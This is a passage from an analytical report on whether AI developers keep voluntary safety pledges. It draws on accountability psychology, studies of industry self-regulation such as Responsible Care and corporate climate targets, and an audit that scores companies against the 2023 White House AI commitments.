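A safety framework is hard to classify under these conditions because it works in two ways. Criticism of the framework comes after the company has committed to it, which should provoke bolstering. But the framework also means that the company's assessors know in advance that they will have to justify their verdict on each new model. The experiments suggest that the assessors will think more carefully as a result, provided nobody has announced the verdict yet. That benefit should shrink once the company has named a launch date or an executive has called the model safe, because the assessors then know which answer their superiors want.

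Embedded evaluators could therefore be useful for more than catching distorted assessments, because they can question assessors during drafting, before the assessors commit to a position. Critics who read the published report are too late to do this. Ideally, the evaluator's views should be hard to predict. METR and Apollo Research have published a good deal about AI risk, so assessors may be able to guess what these evaluators want to hear and simply write that.

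People who know in advance that they must justify a judgment may think more carefully without reaching a better answer. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) asked 160 undergraduates to predict, for example, a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some participants also received irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. Such details tend to pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions than among those who did not. They also responded more to additional useful information, so they were using more of all the information without judging better what mattered. Similarly, an assessor who wants a report to look thorough could obscure one alarming test result by including twenty reassuring but uninformative ones.

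*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers about American intelligence agencies, describes a more basic limit. An analyst judging whether a country is building nuclear weapons can miss a real programme or raise a false alarm. Unless accountability leads the analyst to use better information or reason better, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

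The same is true of deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the test scores of safe and dangerous models follow two bell curves of equal width, and that dangerous models score two standard deviations higher on average. If the assessor puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, the test misses about 16% of dangerous models and wrongly flags about 16% of safe ones. An assessor worried about causing a needless delay might raise the cut-off by one standard deviation, which would reduce false alarms to about 2% but miss half of the dangerous models. Pressure from safety researchers could move the cut-off the other way, but only better tests, or better use of their results, would reduce both kinds of error at once.

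### Answering for the method or for the result

A company can hold its assessors accountable for following a sound method or for being right. Laboratory studies mostly favour accountability for method. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to justify their procedure put less into failing projects, estimated probabilities more realistically and searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed explanation is that people feel safe if they can defend their procedure, whereas fear of a bad result makes them rigid.

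They also doubt that this advantage carries over to organisations. Participants in most of the experiments did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually know exactly which procedures their employer approves of and can satisfy the employer by following them, even if the procedures are poor. A safety framework that lists the required tests precisely may therefore give staff less reason to ask whether those tests are the right ones.

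The experiments also differed in how respectfully they treated people. Participants who had to justify their procedure usually expected an interview about their reasoning, while those responsible for results sometimes met no one and received a bonus for accuracy. Some of the apparent benefit of having to justify a procedure may therefore have come from feeling respected. According to Patil and colleagues, changing one or two words can turn a request for an explanation into a demand. An evaluator who asks a safety team to help outsiders understand its reasoning might get a more candid answer than one who orders it to defend its conclusions.

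Holding people accountable for results can also lead them to manipulate those results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, which harmed the firm as a whole. An AI developer's staff could similarly keep a test result below a threshold by choosing when to run the test or which version of a model to test.

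However, the laboratory advantage of holding people accountable for their method rather than their results may not hold in longer experiments. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy outperformed those held accountable for their method, and the gap widened over time. Unlike participants in a single session, they could learn from their mistakes. AI developers can't learn about catastrophes that way, because even one would be unacceptable. But assessors could be held accountable for results without waiting for a disaster if they recorded what they expect a model to do in later tests or after release, then checked those predictions.

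In the largest survey of this research, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) covered 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They report many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but warn that the findings cannot always be applied directly to public administration. According to their supplement, they searched for published articles, books and conference papers containing the words "accountability" and "experiment". Experiments that found no effect are less likely to be published, so the survey probably makes accountability look more effective than it is.

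### Whether people do what they promised

Most of these experiments measure how people think and judge, but a promise is supposed to change what people do. The most favourable evidence comes from small environmental pledges. Lokhorst and colleagues pooled studies in 2013 and found that people who committed to actions such as recycling or saving energy did more of them, on average, than people who had made no commitment. However, researchers often combined the pledges with other forms of encouragement, so it is difficult to say how much the pledge itself contributed. The actions were also easy for a household to take.

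In 1994, Stone and colleagues had students record a speech urging others to use condoms, supposedly for a school health programme. Some of the students also had to recall times when they had failed to use condoms themselves. Of those who did both, 83% then bought condoms, compared with 33% of those who only gave the speech. Psychologists call this method induced hypocrisy. The result suggests that a developer would keep its promises better if its staff regularly listed the ways in which it had fallen short. However, the students recalled their failures privately and could correct their behaviour immediately. A company that reads about its failures in a newspaper may well defend itself instead.

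Expressing good values can also make people feel freer to act against them later, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In experiments by Monin and Miller in 2001, people who had first had a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2015 and estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott corrected for unpublished null results in 2019 and got estimates ranging from roughly zero to 0.18. Safety commitments could therefore have a licensing effect on AI developers, but the evidence is too weak to predict confidently that a company will behave worse because it made one.

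Announcing an intention raises a similar worry. Gollwitzer and colleagues reported in 2009 that students who cared about becoming lawyers, for instance, worked less hard towards that goal after someone noticed their intention to work for it. They argued that this recognition makes people feel they already are what they hope to become. The samples were small. The effect also concerned people's identities, so it seems more relevant to a company that calls itself a leader in safety than to one that promises to run a test by March.

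Escalation of commitment is probably the biggest danger for a company with a bad rule. In a 1976 business exercise by Barry Staw, students divided research money between two divisions of a company and later learned how their choice had turned out. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million of a new $20 million fund, while those who had inherited the same failure from someone else gave it roughly $9 million. People who feel responsible for a decision may therefore spend more on it because it is failing. A developer could keep a useless test for the same reason, even without the audience costs that Fearon describes.

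A hostile audience can make people more likely to persist with a failing policy. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, summarised by Tetlock and colleagues, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into such a policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. They found it harder than unaccountable participants to write off what they had already spent. Observers may encourage this persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner reported in 2021 that people place more trust in decision makers who stick with a losing course.

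One traditional explanation for these findings, the theory of cognitive dissonance, has recently lost support. It holds that people feel discomfort when their actions contradict their beliefs, and reduce it by changing the beliefs. The standard test asks people to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory's main prediction is that those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those who feel they have no choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the test in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants and reported in 2024 that freedom of choice made no difference. Writing the essay did shift attitudes more than writing about something neutral.

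Bolstering may still be real despite this, because it can be explained without dissonance theory. Tetlock and colleagues had already pointed out that their committed participants might have been either reducing dissonance or preparing to make a good impression. The second explanation fits a company's public statements rather well.

### Why the findings point in different directions

Differences in when people commit themselves and what they can still do afterwards explain much of the disagreement. A household that has promised to recycle can still do so, whereas a manager who has already made a bad investment can only admit the mistake or defend it. Promises about future work should therefore do more good than statements that existing work is adequate. A developer that promises to run a new test before its next release still has something to do, whereas declaring its current safeguards sufficient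 mainly commits it to defending them.

The audience's effect also depends partly on when it pays attention. The students in Gollwitzer's research received recognition when they announced their intention, before doing the work, while the accountable participants in Tetlock's experiments expected questions later. AI developers get plenty of attention when they sign a pledge at a summit or the White House, but often much less when a report is due a year later. Governments could improve on this fairly easily by using the signing to set a date when someone will ask each company what it has done.

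Making a promise more specific can help or harm. A vague promise lets a company enjoy a good reputation while doing very little, and licensing and premature satisfaction are most plausible in that case. But if a specific rule is wrong, the company has more to lose by admitting it. One remedy would be to promise from the start that outsiders will review the rule on a set date and may recommend dropping it, so that the company could then change the rule without breaking its promise.

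All of this is an after-the-fact explanation of the results. The experiments used different tasks, people and measures, and none varied timing, audience and detail together. Researchers could test the combination by asking experienced risk assessors to judge the same ambiguous evidence after making a vague promise, a specific one or none, and introducing critics before or after their first verdict.

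### From individuals to companies

Some of these mechanisms seem to operate only within one person. In the licensing experiments, the same person gained the moral credit and later misbehaved. At a developer, a policy team may write the promise, the chief executive may announce it, and an engineer may decide how many tests to run. The engineer has no obvious reason to feel licensed by the chief executive's speech, or uncomfortable about contradicting it. The same problem applies to dissonance and to the premature satisfaction of Gollwitzer's students, except perhaps in founders and executives who regard the company's reputation as their own.

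The findings on accountability apply more easily to organisations, because organisations consist largely of people who answer to one another. An assessor who reports to an executive with known views is much like Tetlock's participants who expected to justify their views to a liberal, and is likely to drift towards the executive's views. The executive who announced the safety framework is like the participants who committed first, and would defend the framework. Together, they could produce a biased risk assessment even if neither intended to.

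Unlike an individual, a company can defend itself by giving the decision to someone else. In Staw's experiment, students put less money into a failure when another person had made the original choice. A developer could therefore have one team write its thresholds and another judge whether a model has crossed them. This would help only if the second team did not depend on the first for promotion and could report to someone who had not already defended the rules in public, such as a board committee.

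A field study of banks offers some support for this. Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks set aside more for bad loans, and wrote off more of them, after senior managers left. New managers had less reason to defend the old loans, but they also had an incentive to take losses early, while people would still blame their predecessors, so the study does not isolate the psychology of commitment. Either way, it suggests that a developer is more likely to admit that a safety rule has failed after the people who wrote it have left.

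Studies of professionals suggest that some benefits of accountability carry over to working life, and perhaps that some harms do not. Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' process, as measured by the time they took, how accurately they recalled the information and whether they avoided overweighting what they had read last. In a 1997 experiment by Hoffman and Patton, irrelevant details weakened auditors' judgments of fraud risk, as they had weakened students' predictions of grades. Having to justify those judgments did not make the problem worse, but it made the auditors more cautious.

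That caution may not transfer to a developer's own assessors. Auditors can be sued for overlooking fraud, so the people they worry about mostly punish missed dangers. The most immediate audience for a developer's assessors may be a product team waiting for permission to launch, which punishes false alarms. The same desire for a defensible answer could make an auditor stricter and an assessor more lenient. External evaluators are more like auditors, although those who depend on the company for their next contract also have a reason to avoid false alarms.

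The evidence about organisations was also limited at first. A 1998 review, described in Hall (2015), found fewer than 50 references to accountability in the management and psychology literature, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Tetlock wrote or co-wrote much of the work described here, including some of its most useful criticism. Agreement between several of these papers is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust the results.

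AI developers also have to satisfy investors, customers, safety researchers, employees and governments, who disagree with each other, whereas Tetlock's participants expected to meet one stranger with one set of opinions. Tetlock told Beck that too many competing demands can lead to paralysis. Unlike the participants, a developer also has communications staff and can choose which audience to address. It may satisfy its customers while treating its safety critics as unreasonable.

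Outsiders may not be able to tell which reaction they are seeing. Tetlock said that researchers can specify in the laboratory whether someone is conforming, bolstering or criticising their own view, but that in politics each reaction has a flattering description and an insulting one. Someone who refuses to move can be called principled or rigid, and someone who reconsiders can be called thoughtful or a flip-flopper. The same ambiguity makes entrenchment hard to identify from a developer's public record. Internal drafts and minutes from before the company replied to its critics would be much better evidence than the reply, because they would show whether anyone had argued for changing the rule and what happened to that argument.

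## Studies of voluntary pledges in other industries

Chemical makers, electric utilities and large listed companies have made public promises much like those of AI developers, and researchers have studied many of these promises. The best studies cover hundreds of firms, including some that promised nothing, and compare the firms on outcomes such as toxic emissions. But no researcher assigned the pledges at random, so selection bias is still the main obstacle to measuring their effects.

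### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could damage the rest. The association therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

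Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities and left each company to set its own targets, much as AI safety frameworks leave developers to set their own thresholds. The pollution code required continual reductions without specifying their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

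King and Lenox measured the results using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions whether or not they belong to any programme. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

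Firms whose plants were dirtier than comparable ones were more likely to belong to the programme, whereas the usual worry about selection is that cleaner firms will join. A dirty firm may have more to gain from membership because it makes the firm look like the others. After joining, members improved no faster than other firms.

King and Lenox left open whether the programme did harm, and *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, explains why. One of the two earlier analyses found that members improved more slowly than non-members, but it did not correct for selection. If firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, the programme would look worse than it was. The other analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms and found no statistically significant effect, but it relied on the few plants whose membership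 changed and on poor output data. For example, a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed selection with instrumental variables, factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local regulators forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would become cheaper for the company as a whole. If it then joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, although the New Jersey clean-up would not directly reduce pollution there. Researchers can then compare plants that belong to the programme because of events elsewhere with similar plants that don't belong.

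*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1%.

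Comparing participants directly with other firms is a poor way to measure the programme's effect. In the early version of the study, the toxicity-weighted intensity of air pollution fell by 11.8% a year among participants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% a year among other firms. But participants had started out dirtier, so they probably had more easy reductions to make. The Clean Air Act was also forcing heavy emitters of hazardous pollutants to install better equipment, whether or not they had made a pledge.

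The instrumental method also has a weakness, because a company that must clean up one plant might move dirty production to another, raising pollution there for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. If companies did this often, the 15.9% figure overstates the harm. The finding of no average benefit is fairly secure, because two teams reached it using different methods, but the size of the harm is less certain.

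A pledge could lead a company to pollute more by relieving outside pressure. King and Lenox suggest that a member could use its participation as insurance, since it could show after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Campaigners would also find it harder to single out the worst members if they could not tell good ones from bad. This fits the substitution hypothesis well, since the pledge would replace some of the pressure that had kept firms careful.

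Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument for membership, assuming that this pressure has no direct effect on accidents. That assumption is debatable, because a company that rebuilds a plant to satisfy pollution inspectors may also make it safer.

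If both results are right, the same codes helped prevent accidents while emissions rose. One plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas emissions mostly harm its neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be better at keeping promises to protect their model weights from theft than promises to limit risks to other people.

### Early and late joiners

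Companies may sign the same pledge for different reasons, and when they sign can help show why. In the 1990s, American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions under a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance and late joiners only symbolically. They argue that the two groups faced different institutional pressures.

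An average across all members can hide progress by some of them. Suppose 20 early joiners cut their emissions by 10% and 40 late joiners of the same size made no cuts. The average cut would be 3.3%, and an evaluator might dismiss the programme even though a third of its members kept their pledges.

Joining early may only be a sign that a firm was already serious, in which case pressing a reluctant company to sign early would achieve little. But outsiders can still reasonably use the date a firm joined to decide which firms to check first. On this evidence, developers that published a safety framework before the Seoul summit are likely to take it more seriously than those that wrote one because the summit's commitments required it.

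Whether a firm keeps its side of an agreement also depends on the government. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* examines cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France in which firms voluntarily agreed with regulators to pollute less. It finds that the agreements took effect when regulators could credibly commit to the objectives. Regulators were less credible where many bodies shared power and many outside groups could influence policy. This is a bad sign for agreements between AI developers and the White House, since a president cannot bind Congress, the states or a successor.

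### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Responsible Care let companies avoid naming a figure. Corporate emissions targets normally include a figure and a deadline, so it should be easy to see whether a company has met its target. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) identified 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared.

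The remaining 633 firms, or 61%, apparently succeeded. The pandemic probably helped some of them by cutting emissions across much of the economy in 2020, and others may have chosen easy targets. These figures do not show how far the same firms would have cut emissions without a target, so they cannot establish whether the targets worked. They are much more informative about what happens to companies that miss their targets.

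Firms that missed their emissions targets faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the company disclosed it than to investigate for themselves. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research, reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes. The failures also had no significant effect on shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that announcing a target had improved both media coverage and ratings.

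This is a serious problem for the theory that reputation enforces promises. If outsiders learned of failures only from the press, their chance of noticing one was 3 in 88. At that rate, the loss of trust from being caught would have to be more than 29 times the burden of keeping the promise to deter a breach. Investors can also read company reports, so the true chance of detection was presumably higher, but investors did not react either.

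The 320 vanished targets are also evidence against strong entrenchment. A company that felt bound by its announcement would defend the target or strain to meet it, but these companies seem to have let theirs lapse without much trouble. Entrenchment probably requires that people are still paying attention when the deadline arrives. AI developers may get that attention, because journalists and safety researchers follow a handful of companies closely, which nobody could do for a thousand.

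Climate targets have since become routine. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed one in 2025, but warns that many of these targets are at risk.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 chief executives who signed it declared that companies should serve their workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as their shareholders. The statement contained no figures, deadlines or penalties, so it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it.

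*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined the governance documents of companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement committing to serve all stakeholders. Those documents should have changed if the companies meant to treat stakeholders differently, but most companies kept guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed that companies explain how they would carry out the statement, most replied that signing it did not require them to change anything.

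*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) compared signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose with their peers, and found no evidence that the signatories treated workers and communities better, either before or after they signed. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, emitted more carbon and relied more on government subsidies. An early draft also found that they spent more on lobbying than other firms in their industries, according to National Law Review's *Were BRT Signatories Virtue Signaling Without Virtue?*. Since the signatories did no better before the statement than after it, the pledge probably had little effect in either direction.

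*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reports more favourable results. Signatories were slightly more likely to leave Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and had better ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record. These findings are compatible with the others because they concern different behaviour. Leaving Russia was a single conspicuous decision, and campaigners published lists of companies that stayed. A breach of labour law at one warehouse rarely attracts such attention. The ratings are weak evidence, since Jiang and colleagues found that companies can improve theirs just by announcing a target.

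### Whether lobbying follows the promise

Between 2006 and 2009, American firms spent over a billion dollars lobbying on climate-related bills and issues. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, compared this spending with greenhouse gas emissions at 1,141 firms and found that the cleanest and dirtiest firms spent more than those in between. Heavy emitters have an obvious reason to oppose a carbon price, while clean firms might support one because their rivals would pay most of it.

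Spending figures cannot show which of these motives a company has, because American law does not require companies to disclose which positions they lobby for. IR Impact's *When corporations take credit for green deeds* (2018) quotes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's complaint that oil executives claimed to support a carbon price while their lobbyists in Congress opposed any action. Similarly, an AI developer that doubles its lobbying budget after signing a safety pledge might be trying to pass a safety law or to block one.

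InfluenceMap, a think tank, examines what companies tell governments about climate policy. Its analysts gather corporate disclosures, public statements and responses to official consultations, and judge whether each supports or opposes climate policy. In their recent European work, they gave more weight to recent and formal actions, according to ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned*. A letter to a regulator therefore counts for more than a paragraph in an annual report. InfluenceMap also considers what a company's trade associations do, so a company can't improve its score by leaving unpopular lobbying to them.

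InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) applied this approach to 293 large companies, judging them against guidance from a United Nations expert group. Under this guidance, companies with net-zero pledges must not lobby to undermine ambitious climate policies, either directly or through trade associations. InfluenceMap judged 58% of the companies to be at risk of greenwashing, with 21.5% at significant risk and 36.5% at moderate risk. The significant-risk group included the carmaker Stellantis, which had urged the American environmental regulator to weaken proposed emissions standards for cars, according to Sludge's *Hundreds of Companies Are Undermining Their Climate Pledges With Lobbying* (2023).

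InfluenceMap chose the 293 companies because data on their targets and communications were available, so the 58% may not apply to large companies in general. The figure also includes no comparison with similar companies that made no pledge. Many companies lobbied against the goals they had endorsed, but they might have lobbied the same way without endorsing them.

Later figures are more encouraging. InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* reports that the share of politically active companies whose advocacy matched scientific guidance on reaching net zero rose from 5% in 2020 to 15% in 2024. Thred's *European firms reportedly improving climate action lobbying* and ESG Post describe a similar trend in InfluenceMap's analysis of 200 large European companies:

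| Lobbying in Europe | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies aligned with climate goals | 3% | 23% |
| Companies misaligned with them | 34% | 14% |
| Industry associations lobbying for science-based policy | 2% | 12% |

Pledges may have contributed to this, but so may European climate laws, which changed what companies had to gain or lose. The gap between companies and associations is probably more useful to researchers studying AI. A company can write letters supporting a bill while its membership fees fund an association that opposes it, so a study of the company's own letters would miss the lobbying it funds through the association.

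### Access and the demand for regulation

A promise can help a company politically even if its lobbying positions stay the same. Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, argues that policymakers have too little time to assess every firm that wants to be heard, so they use a firm's reputation for social responsibility as a shortcut. He found that firms with better reputations were more likely to be invited to testify before congressional committees. Access doesn't guarantee influence, since a committee can hear a firm's advice and ignore it. But companies may sometimes gain access through promises they have not yet kept, because announcing targets can improve their reputations.

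Companies can also use voluntary programmes to make new laws seem unnecessary. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the chemical industry's association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether such efforts can succeed.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about firms' voluntary programmes, then measured their support for government rules. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Even modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules, including among the activists and officials, who might have been expected to recognise a weak offer.

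In these experiments, voluntary measures weakened the demand for regulation only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Participation by a few companies did not persuade people that a law was unnecessary, presumably because the others would still have needed one. The experiments provide the best causal evidence that voluntary measures can have this effect, but they measured opinions, and a legislator voting on a real bill also hears from donors, colleagues and opponents of the industry.

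A pledge that covers a whole industry is the most likely to weaken support for a law and the hardest to evaluate, because no firms remain outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost all firms typically adopt such programmes at the same time. They could study Responsible Care partly because most chemical firms never joined. The White House accord of 2026 looks more like the programmes in those concentrated industries.

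### What the effective pledges had in common

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, lists features of effective programmes. They rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for negotiating new rules as circumstances change.

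Self-regulation was much stronger in the American nuclear industry than in the chemical industry. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice shared its assessment of a plant with the federal regulator, according to King and Lenox. In one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A plant manager who received a bad review from the institute therefore risked federal action as well as embarrassment among peers.

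Responsible Care began to require independent certification of every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King, citing a federal report, credits his research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise, though he is not a neutral judge of that. The large increases in pollution that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured all came from the years before certification. Their results are therefore evidence against unverified self-regulation, but they cannot show that verification would have solved the problem.

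Specific targets seem to help less than one might expect. The climate targets for 2020 were far more exact than the Responsible Care codes, yet hundreds disappeared because nobody was responsible for following up on them. A figure and a deadline make a pledge verifiable, but someone still has to check it and impose a consequence if it is missed. AI companies' existing pledges would probably gain more from an outside checker with the power to report failures to a regulator than from another exact threshold.

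This ranking rests on a few programmes that differed in many ways. Nuclear plants had strict outside review, a powerful regulator and owners who knew that another accident could end the industry. Any of these might explain why their self-regulation was more demanding. Industries may also accept verification only when they already intend to comply, which would again be a selection effect, this time at the level of the programme.

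### How far the evidence applies to AI

The small number of AI developers limits what researchers could learn from statistics, even with perfect measurements. Suppose that six of seven leading developers signed a pledge and the seventh was the most reckless. If the pledge had no effect and signing had nothing to do with caution, the non-signer would still be the most reckless by chance one time in seven, or about 14%. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%. By contrast, King and Lenox could compare 130 members with more than a thousand other firms.

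AI also changes faster than these studies can follow. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used 14 years of data and published their findings in 2013, after the programme had adopted certification. An AI developer may release several models and rewrite its safety framework within two years. Researchers who wait for a long record would be evaluating a policy that no longer exists, but they would have very few observations if they started sooner.

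Measurement may be the hardest problem. King and Lenox judged chemical firms by their emissions because serious accidents were too rare to be a useful measure of any one company. Emissions are harmful in themselves, and plants release them every day. The most serious AI harms are also rare, but researchers have no equally good everyday measure. Safety tests are easy to count, but a developer could double the number by running undemanding ones.

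The chemical studies were possible because American law required plants to report emissions whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. Most comparisons of AI developers still depend on what the companies choose to publish. If the law required AI developers to report incidents in a standard form, whether or not they had signed pledges, researchers could begin a similar comparison, although it would take years and include very few companies.

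## Audits of whether AI developers keep their promises

The 2023 White House commitments included no monitoring system, so anyone checking compliance has to start with what the companies publish about themselves. In the most detailed attempt, Wang and colleagues scored all 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies had signed. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

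The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. This agreement was only moderate, because companies earned about half of the available points, and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' audit, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The abstract on the journal page gives an average score of 52%, but other versions of the abstract and the results give 53% or 54%. Part of the discrepancy comes from Palantir, which gets zero for protecting model weights in the text but full marks in the detailed table.

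Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some nondisclosure is reasonable, since describing defences in detail may help an attacker. But each of the three security points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

Anthropic's score, set out in Wang and colleagues' full version, shows how the method works:

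| Commitment | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Staff and outside experts attacked its models, covering the listed risks |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | It belongs to an industry safety forum and gives the US AI Safety Institute early access to models |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | It describes security measures and an insider-risk programme, but does not state that it restricts access to weights |
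| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 of 2 | It runs a reward programme that covers its AI models |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | Default points, because it makes no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Its model reports cover abilities, limits, uses, risks and tests |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | It earns points for safety research and child protection, but not for privacy or empowering its trust and safety team |
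| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses on using its Claude models are not aimed at students or workers, and nothing else qualified |
| **Total** | **24 of 30** | **80%** |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. It missed a security point because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to model weights. Anthropic may well have restricted it. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish any.

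The researchers gave companies credit for constructive steps even when they were also doing something that worked against those steps, so a point does not prove good conduct. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, something they also do to sell them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. This is roughly what we would expect if the promises had no effect, since the companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interest. But a company might also have stronger safeguards than it publicly discloses.

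### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The scores give good reason to suspect such a selection effect.

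Being a large developer of advanced models seems to predict a high score better than signing early does. Inflection signed on the same day in July as OpenAI and Google but scored only 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability from the September group. The other six July signatories averaged 74% and took the top six places. They were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and everyone else.

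The two groups also had different tasks. Some signatories largely do not develop models, and the researchers concede that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them. These companies could score badly without neglecting any danger.

The audit also has no score for the period before the promises. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The whole 24-point gap between the groups could have existed before any company signed the White House commitments. The same problem arises with Climate Challenge, where utilities that joined early cooperated more fully than those that joined late.

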